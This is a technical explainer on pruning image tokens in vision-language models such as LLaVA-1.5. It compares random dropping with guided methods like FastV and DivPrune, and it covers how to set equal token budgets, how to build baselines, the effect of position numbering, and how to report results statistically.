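# When random image-token dropping stops matching guided selection: the effect of pruning ratio and insertion layer

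## How image tokens enter a language model and how they are dropped

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Before the language model runs, an image encoder divides the picture into small square patches and produces a vector for each one. The language model receives these vectors, called visual tokens, together with the tokens of the question. One picture yields hundreds or thousands of visual tokens, usually far more than the question has words, and processing them takes most of the computation. To reduce this computation, many methods discard most of the visual tokens without retraining the model.

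Any method that drops image tokens needs a rule for which ones to keep, and an obvious test of the rule is whether it beats keeping the same number at random. Random dropping generally does about as well as guided selection when the share of tokens dropped is moderate, or at almost any share when the drop happens deep enough in the language model. The better selection rules outperform random dropping when about 90% of tokens are dropped before the language model or in its first layers, most clearly on tasks that depend on small details such as printed text.

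### One image, from pixels to answer

LLaVA-1.5 is the model researchers use most often for these comparisons. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it from an encoder, a projector and a language model, as described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. The encoder is CLIP, a vision network trained to match images with captions. It divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into a 24-by-24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels on a side, and produces one vector per patch, for a total of 576.

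The projector is a small two-layer network that maps each vector into the space the language model uses to represent words, without changing the number of vectors. The language model is Vicuna, with either 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers and the encoder has 24.

The input to those 32 layers is always a general system prompt, then the 576 visual tokens, then the question. The visual tokens are ordered row by row from the top of the picture, so the last ones come from the bottom. The text is typically fewer than 100 tokens. Each layer moves information between tokens and then transforms every token separately. After the final layer, the vector at the last position determines the first word of the answer. The model appends that word to the input and repeats the process for the next one.

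Newer models do not have a fixed number of visual tokens. In Qwen2.5-VL, the number grows with image resolution and can reach several thousand (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*). Its predecessor Qwen2-VL also merges four neighbouring patches into each token. Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, argue that a merged token carries more information, so removing a given number of them could hurt performance more than in LLaVA-1.5. The same pruning percentage can also leave very different numbers of tokens. Removing 90% leaves about 58 in LLaVA-1.5, but 288 in its successor LLaVA-NeXT when that model produces its maximum of 2,880.

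### Pruning ratio, insertion layer and crossover

The pruning ratio is the share of visual tokens removed, and the keep ratio is the share that remains. For LLaVA-1.5, the same few settings recur across papers: removing 66.7% of visual tokens leaves 192, 75% leaves 144, 77.8% leaves 128, and 88.9% leaves 64.

The insertion layer is the point where image tokens are dropped. Dropping at layer 0 happens before the language model, so none of its layers processes the discarded tokens. Dropping at layer K happens after the K-th layer. If tokens are dropped at layer 2 of LLaVA-1.5, the first two layers process all 576 image tokens and the other 30 process only those that were kept.

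Guided selection uses a score to choose which image tokens to keep, while random dropping keeps a set drawn uniformly at random. The crossover is the pruning ratio or layer at which the gap between a guided method and random dropping closes or changes sign. If a method ties with random dropping at 50% pruning and clearly outperforms it at 90%, its crossover lies somewhere between those ratios. A crossover is specific to one method, benchmark and model, and some methods have none because they never outperform random dropping.

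### What attention measures

Attention is the operation by which a layer moves information from one token to another. From each token's vector the layer computes three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every token j, divides by the square root of the vectors' length d, and turns the results into positive weights that sum to one:

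A(i, j) = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

The update for token i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. The weight A(i, j) is usually called "the attention from i to j", and the table of weights is the attention map. A layer runs several copies of this operation in parallel, called heads, and pruning methods generally average their maps.

Attention in a language model is causal, so each token's update can use only that token and the ones before it. LLaVA-1.5 places the image before the question, so the vectors of the visual tokens contain no information about the question at any layer. A selection rule that responds to the question must get that information from the text tokens. In the image encoder, by contrast, every patch can use information from every other patch.

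Ranking tokens by their attention weights also conflicts with FlashAttention, a fast implementation that most systems use to compute attention. FlashAttention returns the updated vectors without storing the attention map, so a ranking method ordinarily has to give it up in the layers where it takes its scores. Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Looking for "Important Tokens" in Multimodal Language Models*, estimate that FlashAttention roughly doubles speed and makes memory grow in proportion to the number of tokens instead of its square.

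### Rules that rank tokens by attention

The practice of dropping visual tokens inside the language model goes back to FastV, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, introduced. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 image-text pairs and measured how much attention each kind of token received while the model wrote its answers. In the first two layers an average visual token received half as much as an average token of the system prompt. In the remaining 30 layers it received 0.21% as much. Their explanation was that the early layers gather the image's content into a few text tokens, after which most visual tokens contribute little. FastV acts on this in three steps:

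1. Run the first K layers with every token present.
2. Score each visual token j by the attention from the last text token, averaged over the H heads: s(j) = (1/H) Σₕ Aₕ(last, j).
3. Keep the m tokens with the highest scores and delete the others from all later layers.

With K = 2 and half the visual tokens removed, Chen and colleagues cut the arithmetic of LLaVA-1.5-13B by about 45% with no loss in average performance. They describe the score as the average attention a token receives from all other tokens, but later papers, including Wen and colleagues' and Wu and colleagues', describe it as the attention received from the last text token. From here on, "FastV" refers to the version with the last text token. Neither version can work at layer 0 because the language model has not yet computed any attention, so Chen and colleagues ranked the tokens at random there.

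FastV's score has been influential. *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tabulates six attention-based methods, and four of them rank tokens this way, differing mainly in how often they drop tokens and whether they merge some. The score has a known position bias, favouring tokens late in the sequence, which lie at the bottom of the image. *Beyond Text-Visual Attention* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) traces this bias to the language model's position encoding. Attention tends to fade with distance under this encoding, so the bottom rows get more of it because they are nearest to the question. On several common benchmarks, FastV performs worse than random dropping.

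SparseVLM changes which text tokens supply the scores. The last token of a prompt may have little to do with the image, and so may many of the words before it. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *SparseVLM*, therefore begin by picking out the relevant words, which they call raters:

1. Before the language model runs, compare every text token with every visual token by dot product, apply a softmax, and average over the visual tokens. Text tokens with at least the mean score become raters.
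2. At a given layer, score each visual token by its average attention from the raters: s(j) = (1/|R|) Σ A(i, j), summing over the raters i in the set R.
3. Delete the N lowest-scoring tokens, where N = λ × (L − rank P). Here L is the number of visual tokens still present, P is the table of attention from text to visual tokens, and λ is a scaling factor.
4. Take the better-scoring part of the deleted tokens, group similar ones together, and add each group up into a single new token.

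The third step adapts the ratio to the image, on the reasoning that a low rank indicates redundancy. But the rank of P cannot exceed its number of text rows, which is usually far below 576, so at the first drops λ largely determines how many tokens are removed. The fourth step matters for any comparison with random dropping, because it passes on some content from the removed tokens, which a pure dropping method would lose.

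Image tokens can also be scored by attention inside the image encoder. CLIP adds a class token to the patches, and its vector serves as a summary of the whole image. Pruning keeps the m patches that receive the most attention from this token. Zhang and colleagues found that the top 20% of visual tokens received about 80% of this attention, whereas attention from the last text token in the language model was spread far more evenly. Concentrated attention makes it easier to choose which tokens to drop. For encoders without a class token, they use the average attention that each patch receives from the others. Their method, VisPruner, selects only some of its tokens this way and fills the rest with tokens that differ from one another.

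That last addition responds to a weakness of ranking by score. Each token is scored without regard to which others are kept. If two patches of the same red bus are nearly identical, both score high and are kept, although the second adds almost nothing to the first. Wen and colleagues make this a central objection to importance scores, and the problem becomes more serious as the token budget shrinks.

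### Rules that keep tokens different from one another

DivPrune addresses the duplication directly. Alvar, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *DivPrune*, define the distance between two visual tokens as one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Among all subsets of m tokens, they look for the one whose smallest pairwise distance is largest. No two tokens in such a subset are close duplicates, since a single close pair would pull the minimum down. The procedure is short:

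1. Compute the distances between all pairs of visual tokens.
2. Start with the token whose nearest neighbour is farthest away.
3. Add the token whose distance to its nearest already selected token is largest.
4. Repeat the third step until there are m tokens.

Alvar and colleagues call DivPrune's result an exact solution, but the algorithm they print is greedy, and *VLM-Pruner* (2025) also describes it that way. A greedy search never revises its early choices and does not in general find the best subset. The subset DivPrune returns may therefore not be optimal by its own definition, though this hardly matters in practice.

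A more serious concern is that the raw vectors, according to *Centering before Pruning* (2026), share a common mean direction, which compresses the angles between them and weakens the contrast the distance rule relies on. The rule also rewards difference regardless of relevance, so it can keep an odd patch of background instead of a second patch of the object in question. *VLM-Pruner* notes that this kind of selection can scatter the kept tokens and miss fine detail.

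DART, from Wen and colleagues, aims at the same redundancy with less computation. It compares the tokens with a handful of reference tokens, the pivots:

1. Choose the pivots, at most 2% of all tokens, by the size of their key or value vectors or simply at random.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between each pivot and each remaining visual token.
3. For each pivot, set a similarity threshold that yields the desired pruning ratio, and mark the tokens at or below it.
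4. Keep the pivots and every marked token, and drop the rest.

Read literally, the fourth step drops a token only if it is above the threshold for every pivot. DART never compares two non-pivot tokens, so two near-duplicates that are far from all the pivots can both be kept, which DivPrune's rule is designed to prevent. In return, selection takes at most 0.08 seconds. Wen and colleagues also found that random pivots did about as well as carefully chosen ones, so a competitive guided method can include a random step.

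### What each rule requires

*SparseVILA* (2025) divides selection rules into query-aware ones, which use the question, and query-agnostic ones, which use the image alone. Rules also differ in whether they need attention maps, but this division does not exactly match the first.

| Selector | What decides whether a token stays | Usual place of the drop | Needs the question | Needs attention maps |
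|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastV | Attention from the last text token | After layer 2 | Yes | Yes, from the language model |
| SparseVLM | Mean attention from selected text tokens | Several layers | Yes | Yes, from the language model |
| Encoder attention | Attention from the class token | Layer 0 | No | Yes, from the encoder |
| DivPrune | Distance to the nearest token already kept | Layer 0 | No | No |
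| DART | Similarity to the pivots | Inside the language model | Only if some pivots are text | No |

The entries for DART and SparseVLM need qualification. *VLM-Pruner* describes DART's pivots as a mixture of text and visual tokens, which would let the question indirectly affect which image tokens are kept. Zhang and colleagues found a way to recover SparseVLM's attention scores while keeping FlashAttention, but Wen and colleagues list SparseVLM among the methods that cannot use FlashAttention and measured it as slower than FastV at a similar amount of arithmetic.

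*Can Visual Input Be Compressed?* (Peng, Du and colleagues, 2025) groups methods by where they prune, with DivPrune on the encoder side, FastV and DART inside the language model, and SparseVLM in a hybrid group. A comparison that runs each method at its default setting therefore varies both the insertion layer and the selection rule, so either could cause a difference in the results.

### The recurring benchmarks

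Seven benchmarks come up again and again. They differ greatly in how much fine detail an answer requires.

- MME asks yes/no questions about perception and reasoning. Some papers report only the perception part (about 1,510 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B) and others the total (about 1,860).
- MMBench asks multiple-choice questions about perception and reasoning, and shuffles the options to catch lucky guesses.
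- POPE tests for hallucination by asking whether a given object is in the picture.
- TextVQA asks questions that require reading text in a photograph, such as a sign or a label.
- OCRBench tests text recognition more directly, on material that includes handwriting and documents.
- DocVQA asks questions about scanned document pages, where the answer is often a few small characters.
- RefCOCO gives a phrase and asks for a box around the object it describes; in Wen and colleagues' tests a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box, as a share of the area the two cover together, exceeds one half.

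## Setting equal token budgets for drops at different layers

A result labelled "64 tokens" usually means that 64 image tokens remain after the drop. That number determines the compute needed to run the model only if the drop happens before the language model. If LLaVA-1.5 drops to 64 tokens after layer 2, its first two layers alone process more than half as many image tokens as all 32 layers do with a drop to 64 at layer 0. Comparing random and guided selection requires the same budget for both, but papers define the budget differently.

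### The average token budget

One remedy is to average the number of visual tokens over the layers. Suppose a model with L layers receives n visual tokens and keeps m of them after layer K. The first K layers process n tokens each and the other L − K process m each, so

average = (K·n + (L − K)·m) / L

Solving for m gives the number of tokens a method may keep if its average has to equal some budget B:

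m = (L·B − K·n) / (L − K)

In LLaVA-1.5, an average of 64 image tokens per layer gives a total of 32 × 64 = 2,048 across the 32 layers. If the drop comes after layer 2, the first two layers use 2 × 576 = 1,152 of these, which leaves 896 for the other 30 layers, or about 30 each. If it comes after layer 3, the first three layers use 1,728, which leaves about 11 for each of the other 29.

| Place of the drop | Tokens kept for an average of 192 | Tokens kept for an average of 64 |
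|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 192 (33%) | 64 (11%) |
| After layer 1 | 180 (31%) | 47 (8%) |
| After layer 2 | 166 (29%) | 30 (5%) |
| After layer 3 | 152 (26%) | 11 (2%) |
| After layer 4 | 137 (24%) | Impossible |

Wu and colleagues matched methods this way, and the keep ratios in their supplement agree with the formula. For an average of 64 tokens, they list 0.11 for DivPrune at layer 0, 0.05 for DART at layer 2 and 0.02 for FastV at layer 3. Their keep ratio of 0.46 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, also fits the formula for an average of 50% with a drop at layer 2. One sentence in the supplement gives DART's pruning ratio as 89% for the average of 64, but the formula and their own list of settings both give 95%, so the 89% is probably the average reduction.

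For a method that drops tokens several times, the average is the sum of the tokens present at every layer, divided by L.

### The ceiling on a late drop

Let r be the pruning ratio at the drop, so that m = (1 − r)·n. Substituting this into the formula shows that the average falls by the share

(1 − K/L) · r

Since r cannot exceed 1, a drop after layer K can reduce the average image-token count per layer by at most 1 − K/L. With 32 layers, the maximum reduction is 93.75% for K = 2 and 90.6% for K = 3. Deleting every image token after layer 3 would still leave an average of 54. For K = 4 the minimum average is 72, so no method that starts dropping tokens there can reach an average of 64.

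Early-layer methods therefore collapse near 90% pruning partly because they must keep fewer tokens after the drop to meet the same average. In Wu and colleagues' comparison at an average of 192 tokens, FastV keeps about 152 and DivPrune keeps 192, and their relative performance is close, at 96.2% and 97.6%. At an average of 64, FastV keeps about 11 and DivPrune 64, and their relative performance is 60.9% and 92.4%. The second gap reflects both the quality of the selection and a nearly sixfold difference in tokens kept. When Wu and colleagues moved FastV's drop one layer earlier, it could keep 6% of the tokens instead of 2%. Together with a further random drop at layer 20, this raised its relative performance to 77.8% at the same average.

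The number of tokens kept somewhat exaggerates FastV's disadvantage. Text tokens can take information from the whole image for three layers before FastV drops to 11 image tokens, but they couldn't if a method kept only 11 from layer 0.

The convention for numbering layers matters when the drop is close to the latest layer the token budget allows. Chen and colleagues recommend K = 2 for FastV, whereas Wu and colleagues place its drop at the third layer. With an average budget of 64 image tokens per layer, this one-layer difference reduces the number of tokens kept after the drop from 30 to 11.

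### The same FastV row in three papers

Three papers test FastV on LLaVA-1.5-7B under the label "64 tokens" or "88.9%". Their results are far apart.

| Source | Place of the drop | Tokens kept | Average | POPE score | POPE, share of unpruned score | Relative performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Probably after layer 2 | Not established | Not established | 58.6 | 68% | 78.2% |
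| Peng and colleagues | Layer 2 | Probably 64 | Probably 96 | 51.3 | 64% | Not given |
| Wu and colleagues | Layer 3 | About 11 | 64 | 23.0 | 27% | 60.9% |

Only Wu and colleagues' setting is certain. Peng and colleagues fix K = 2 for every method that prunes inside the language model, but it is less clear whether their token budget is an average over the layers or a final count. Their table heading, "Retain Averaged", suggests an average. Their descriptions suggest a final count, because they say the random baselines keep exactly the target share, and they treat a 66.7% drop before the language model followed by another 66.7% drop inside it as 88.9% pruning. That figure matches the one ninth of tokens left at the end, whereas the average over the layers would be higher. If FastV also kept 64 tokens after layer 2, its average was 96.

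Wen and colleagues describe FastV as pruning after layer 2, but their algorithm takes both the layer and the keep ratio as inputs, and they do not give the values used for their main results. Their efficiency figures for LLaVA-NeXT do not determine these values either. With 320 of 2,880 tokens kept, they report 168 MB of memory for stored keys and values, exactly one ninth of the unpruned model's. Dropping to 320 tokens after layer 2 would leave one sixth, because the first two layers store keys and values for every token. Either 320 is an average across layers, or the memory figure leaves out the early layers.

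The choice of benchmarks accounts for a small part of the gap between 78.2% and 60.9%. Wen and colleagues average over eight benchmarks, and Wu and colleagues average over seven of the same eight. The eighth is VizWiz, which consists of questions from blind people about their own photographs. FastV scores slightly above the unpruned model on VizWiz. Without it, Wen and colleagues' figure falls to 74.9%, so 14 of the 17 points remain.

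The POPE scores are consistent with unequal budgets. POPE's yes/no questions are balanced, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. A score of 23 is almost certainly F1, the measure Wen and colleagues name, which approaches zero when a model answers "no" to nearly everything. The lowest score comes from the setting that keeps only 11 tokens.

The token budget cannot be the only cause, though. On the Chinese version of MMBench, FastV retains 66% of the unpruned score in Wen and colleagues' results, 45% in Wu and colleagues' and 29% in Peng and colleagues'. Yet it probably kept far more tokens in Peng and colleagues' test than the 11 it kept in Wu and colleagues'. DivPrune and random dropping do even worse than FastV on that benchmark in Peng and colleagues' results, which points to a difference in prompts or scoring. Peng and colleagues' unpruned model also scores lower, at 43.5 against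 58.1 in the other two papers.

The same nominal pruning ratio can also be measured from different starting token counts. Qwen2-VL, for example, merges every four patches into one token. Wen and colleagues tested FastV on the 7-billion-parameter version at a nominal 88.9%, once ignoring this merging and once counting it towards the reduction. Relative performance was 84.0% in the first case and 99.6% in the second. By their formula as written, the nominal ratio in the second case is four times the share of tokens that FastV itself removes, so FastV removed about 22% of the tokens.

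### What to hold equal

Matching the final number of image tokens is simple, but it favours late drops because it ignores the computation in earlier layers, which process every token. In Chen and colleagues' tests of FastV on LLaVA-1.5-7B, pruning 90% of image tokens leaves about 58 at any layer. Moving the drop from layer 2 to layer 5 raises the mean score over four benchmarks from 55.2 to 63.1, but it also raises computation from 20% to 28% of the unpruned model's.

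The advantage is larger for methods that prune in stages. In *How Much Can We Prune?*, Cho, Borse and colleagues (2026) match methods by final token count and warn that this does not equalize their compute. One of their baselines for Qwen3-VL-4B, V2Drop, ranks tokens by how much their vectors change between layers and prunes at layers 3, 16 and 22. At a final keep ratio of 10%, it keeps about 46% of tokens after the first drop and 22% after the second. It therefore keeps an average of about 33% across the model's 36 layers, more than three times the budget of a method that prunes to 10% at layer 0.

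Matching the average token budget removes this advantage, but it forces methods that drop tokens late to use pruning ratios near their maximum. *AdaptInfer* (2025) also reports results by average budget, though it restricts its main comparison to methods that prune inside the language model.

Matching operations gives nearly the same result as matching the average for LLaVA-1.5. Chen and colleagues estimate the cost of one layer as

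4nd² + 2n²d + 2ndf

where n is the number of tokens, d the length of their vectors and f the width of the layer's feed-forward network, the part that transforms each token separately. In the 7-billion-parameter model d is 4,096 and f is 11,008. With 576 tokens, the only term that grows with the square of n makes up about 3% of the total, so cost is almost proportional to the number of tokens. At an average of 64, a drop after layer 3 costs only about 2% more than one at layer 0. The squared term matters more for longer inputs. With LLaVA-NeXT's 2,880 tokens and an average of 320, a drop after layer 2 costs about 7% more than one at layer 0.

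Operation counts from different papers are not directly comparable. For the unpruned LLaVA-1.5-7B, Chen and colleagues list 99.3 billion operations and Wu and colleagues list 9.22 trillion. The first figure covers only a single layer, for which the formula gives exactly 99.3 billion with 576 image tokens and 36 text tokens. With the same 36 text tokens, the formula also reproduces all but one of the operation ratios that Chen and colleagues report for this model. For 90% pruning at layer 0, they list 19%, but the formula gives 15%. This error makes dropping at layer 0 appear to save hardly more computation than dropping after layer 2, which they list as 20%.

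Matching measured latency comes closest to what a user cares about. Wu and colleagues timed LLaVA-1.5-7B on TextVQA with one NVIDIA A6000 graphics card:

| Method | Average image tokens | Operations (trillions) | GPU time (ms) | Latency (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 576 | 9.22 | 127.4 | 272.4 |
| FastV | 192 | 4.18 | 76.7 | 224.2 |
| DART | 192 | 4.12 | 75.0 | 218.2 |
| FastV | 64 | 2.59 | 55.7 | 202.0 |
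| DART | 64 | 2.44 | 54.3 | 200.6 |

At an average of 64 image tokens, FastV removes 89% of the image tokens and 72% of the operations but only 26% of the latency. The model still has to encode the image, process all of the text, and generate its answer word by word. Zhang and colleagues report a similar gap for SparseVLM on LLaVA, where operations fall by 54% and GPU time by 37%.

Pruning methods have lower latency when they select tokens with little compute and can keep using FlashAttention, and random dropping needs the least compute of all. One of the best-known speed results for FastV comes from random dropping. Chen and colleagues found that a pruned LLaVA-1.5-13B took 0.341 seconds per example, about the same as the unpruned 7-billion-parameter model at 0.344, when they set K = 0, where their method drops tokens at random.

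Fewer operations do not guarantee a faster model. Wen and colleagues compared FastV, SparseVLM and MustDrop, a method that prunes in several stages, on LLaVA-NeXT at 320 tokens. MustDrop needed the fewest operations, 11.5% of the unpruned total against 12.8% for FastV, but it took 23 minutes 40 seconds, while FastV took 18 minutes 17 seconds. Wen and colleagues suggest that FastV was faster because it gives up efficient attention in one pruning layer, while SparseVLM and MustDrop do so in four.

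Timings are also noisy. Peng and colleagues timed three methods that removed 88.9% of InternVL3-8B's visual tokens before the language model. Processing the input for the whole MME benchmark took 201 seconds with random dropping, 185 with DivPrune and 167 with GPrune, which scores tokens on a similarity graph. The language model should do the same amount of work with all three, and choosing the tokens always took less than half a second. A latency difference of 10% or 15% between two methods may therefore be unrelated to how they select tokens.

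The cleanest way to test whether a selection rule beats chance is to compare it with random dropping at the same layer, keeping the same number of tokens. The final token count, the average token count and the language model's operations after selection then match, so the budgets differ only in the computation used for selection. Comparisons between methods that prune at different layers need an explicit budget. For LLaVA-1.5, the average token count is the most practical choice because it closely tracks the number of operations.

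### What a report of results must state

Readers can reconstruct the budget only if a paper gives the number of visual tokens entering the language model, the number of layers that process all of them, and the number left after each drop. The paper should also say whether its headline figure is a final count or an average, and whether a percentage refers to image patches or to the tokens left after merging. If a method merges discarded tokens into new ones, the count should include the new tokens. For models with variable image sizes, the paper should also report the counts actually used. Cho and colleagues log these counts and note that different rounding rules can shift the ratio slightly.

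A comparison should state whether operation counts cover one layer or the whole model, and whether they include text tokens. Latency figures should include the time spent on selection, and the comparison should report the hardware, batch size, attention implementation and spread between repeated runs. It should also give the unpruned model's scores from the same evaluation code and list the benchmarks included in any average.

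## Building the random, uniform and pooled baselines

A token budget sets how many image tokens a baseline keeps, but not which tokens it keeps, their order, or the positions the language model assigns to them. Changing only the assigned positions can raise random dropping from 9% to 45% accuracy on a task that involves locating an object.

### Random dropping before and inside the language model

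Random dropping at layer 0 takes five steps:

1. Run the image encoder and projector to get n visual tokens.
2. Draw m of the n indices without replacement, with every subset of size m equally likely.
3. Sort the drawn indices, so that the kept tokens stay in their original order.
4. Assign each kept token a position index.
5. Pass the system prompt, the kept tokens and the question to the language model.

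The second step should draw a fixed number of tokens. Keeping each of 576 tokens independently with probability one ninth would give 64 only on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.5.

The third step, sorting the kept tokens by their original position, is easy to overlook. *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning* (Chien, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives every token a random score between 0 and 1 and keeps the m highest. This subset is uniformly random, but its tokens come out in order of score, so without sorting, the language model receives the patches shuffled.

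When tokens are dropped after layer K, the baseline samples from the visual tokens' vectors at that point. All text tokens stay, and the attention mask and position indices shrink to match. Peng and colleagues build both versions.

### Original or renumbered positions

LLaVA-1.5 and most similar models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on the distance between the two tokens. If tokens 10, 200 and 500 remain after dropping, they can keep those indices or be renumbered 1, 2 and 3. Renumbering moves them closer to the question and to each other, and removes the information about where they were in the image.

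Chien and colleagues measured the effect on RefCOCO with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scores 56.1% unpruned. They removed half the visual tokens under four selection rules:

| Selection rule | Renumbered positions | Original positions |
|---|---|---|
| Class-token attention | 15.3% | 51.4% |
| Evenly spaced | 7.8% | 47.1% |
| Random | 9.3% | 45.0% |
| Text-to-image attention | 9.2% | 37.6% |

Random dropping ties with selection by text attention when positions are renumbered but beats it by 7 points when tokens keep their original positions, so the tie came from the numbering and had little to do with selection quality. The rules that sort by score also shuffle the tokens, so their low results reflect both renumbering and shuffling. Evenly spaced selection never shuffles and still falls to 7.8%, so renumbering alone is enough to cause the collapse.

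Apart from the position assigned to each image token, the language model has little information about where a patch was. Chien and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recover each patch's position from its vector at different depths of the image encoder. Accuracy was 98% at the first layer, 62% at layer 12 and under 3% at the layer that feeds the language model. Losing the original positions reduces accuracy much less on tasks that don't require coordinates. On GQA, a benchmark of questions about objects and their relations in a scene, restoring the original positions after class-token pruning raised accuracy only from 60.4% to 61.4%.

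Keeping original positions also has a drawback at higher pruning ratios. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Aware Position Embeddings for Visual Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested both conventions on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 128 tokens kept. With DivPrune, original positions raised RefCOCO accuracy from 4.2% to 38.6% but lowered the MME perception score from 1,364 to 1,146. They attribute the lower score to the gaps left by dropped tokens, which keep the remaining tokens far from the question, where they receive less attention. Consistent with this, on 1,000 TextVQA examples with 64 tokens kept, the text attended less to the image in most layers when positions stayed original.

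The trade-off does not always appear. Using the original positions improved DivPrune on all four benchmarks that Wang and colleagues report for the newer InternVL3.5-8B with a quarter of the tokens kept.

Position numbering matters for any comparison across layers because methods that prune before the language model usually renumber the remaining tokens, while methods that prune inside it usually keep the original indices. A result that seems to favour one insertion layer may therefore be partly due to the numbering. Peng and colleagues write that they truncate the position indices inside the language model to match the reduced token count, but this doesn't make clear which convention they used. A random baseline should use the same convention as the method it is compared with, and a comparison between layers should use one convention throughout or report both.

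### Evenly spaced selection

Uniform selection needs no random numbers. To keep m of n tokens, take the indices ⌊j·n/m⌋ for j = 0, 1, …, m − 1. (Chien and colleagues print a step of N/r, where r is the share kept. With 576 tokens and r = 0.5 that step is 1,152, longer than the whole sequence, so they presumably mean 1/r.)

Tokens spaced evenly along the sequence can be spaced unevenly across the image. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, with 24 in each row. Keeping 144 of them means taking every fourth token, and because 24 is divisible by 4, this picks the same columns in every row. It keeps six full columns and drops everything in the three-patch-wide strips between them. Taking every second token in every second row also keeps 144 tokens but leaves no gap wider than one patch.

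*Feather the Throttle* (Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy, 2024) uses a stride of 2 for its uniform baseline and keeps 196 tokens. Since 196 is 14 squared, the stride must apply to both rows and columns. When pruning after layer 3, the uniform baseline saves 66% of the operations, while the attention-based methods, which remove exactly 75% of the tokens, save 68%. The small difference is consistent with a 27-by-27 grid, where a stride of 2 keeps 27% of the tokens instead of 25%.

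A two-dimensional stride can produce only certain token counts. On LLaVA-1.5's grid, strides of 2 and 3 give 144 and 64 tokens, two of the standard settings, but no whole-number stride gives 192 or 128. Those budgets need a one-dimensional rule or different strides for rows and columns, and a paper should report which it used.

### Average pooling

Pooling divides the grid into windows of a-by-a tokens and replaces each window with the mean of its vectors. On LLaVA-1.5, 2-by-2 windows leave 144 tokens and 3-by-3 windows leave 64. Each new token also needs a position, and the centre of its window is a natural choice.

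The best-known pooled baseline may select tokens rather than average them. Wen and colleagues describe it as direct average pooling, applied at the second layer of the language model. Their printed algorithm computes a pooled grid but never uses it. Instead, it keeps the original token in each window whose vector has the largest L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) and deletes the rest. If their code follows the algorithm, the "Pooling" rows in their results show the effect of selecting one token per window, which is closer to uniform selection than to averaging.

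Their RefCOCO comparison removes 77.8% of the tokens. To match that, pooling would need windows of 4.5 tokens each, but no square window has that size. The pooled and random baselines may also have had different average token budgets, because pooling at the second layer lets at least one layer process the full image, and Wen and colleagues don't name a layer for their random baseline.

### Fresh draws, seeds and spread

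Random dropping should draw a new mask for every image. A single mask reused across a benchmark is a fixed, irregular version of uniform selection. If that mask misses the centre of the picture, it does so for every image, and a larger benchmark does not average out the effect.

The effects of fresh random draws average out across questions, but not completely. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and for 200 of them the draw decides, with even odds, whether the model answers correctly. The number of correct answers then has a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25), or about 7, which is 0.7 percentage points. A one-point lead over a single random run is therefore weak evidence that a method beats random dropping. Averaging five runs reduces the standard deviation to about 0.3 points. When several questions share an image and a draw, their outcomes are positively correlated, which increases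 the standard deviation.

Neither Wen and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues report seeds or a spread for random dropping on the common benchmarks, and Wu and colleagues report neither for their layer-by-layer comparison. Peng and colleagues averaged three runs, but only for their timings.

Wen and colleagues report a spread for one experiment, on Visual Haystacks, where the model must find the relevant image among several. In the easiest setting, random dropping scores 75.2 ± 1.3. The unpruned model has the same spread, at 86.5 ± 1.3, even though it drops no tokens, so the spread probably reflects the sample of questions far more than the random choice of tokens.

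Repeated runs would also help expose clerical errors. In Peng and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a third of the tokens kept, random dropping before the language model and the graph-based method GPrune have identical printed scores on six of ten benchmarks. Two different selections would hardly ever produce so many exact matches, so a copying mistake is the more likely explanation.

Cho and colleagues offer a better model of reporting, although their simple baseline is uniform selection and they have no random one. Their own method uses a partly random offline search to find a good subset of tokens, and they ran it with three seeds on 180 images. At a keep ratio of 20%, relative performance ranged from 91.9% to 96.0%, a spread wider than many published gaps between selection rules. For their main results, they also resampled the images 10,000 times and recomputed the difference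 between two methods on the same images. A comparison with random dropping needs both multiple seeds, to measure variation from the method's random choices, and resampling, to measure variation from the choice of test images.

### What a random draw misses

A short calculation shows why random dropping can be adequate at one ratio and poor at another. Suppose the answer to a question rests on s of the n visual tokens, any one of which is enough. If m tokens survive a uniform draw, the chance that none of the s is among them is

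P(miss) = C(n − s, m) / C(n, m) ≈ (1 − m/n)^s

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The term in brackets is the pruning ratio, so the chance of a miss is roughly the pruning ratio raised to the power s. For LLaVA-1.5, with n = 576:

| Tokens holding the evidence | Miss with 192 kept | Miss with 64 kept | Miss with 32 kept | Pruning ratio at which half the draws miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
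| 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 9 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 93% |
| 30 | 0.000004 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 98% |

When random dropping keeps 64 tokens, an object that covers 30 patches almost always retains at least one token, but a small sign that covers four patches loses all of its tokens in most draws. The pruning ratio at which random dropping starts to fail depends on the size of the evidence, so there is no single critical ratio. A benchmark mixes questions with evidence of many sizes, so its average score declines gradually and doesn't show where each kind of question fails.

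The same numbers give an upper bound on how much a better selector could gain over random dropping. On a yes/no benchmark, a model that guesses whenever it misses the evidence still gets half of those questions right. With 64 tokens kept, a perfect selector would then beat random dropping by about 31 points if the evidence covers four patches, but by little more than one point if it covers 30, so even an excellent selection rule would look no better than random dropping in the second case.

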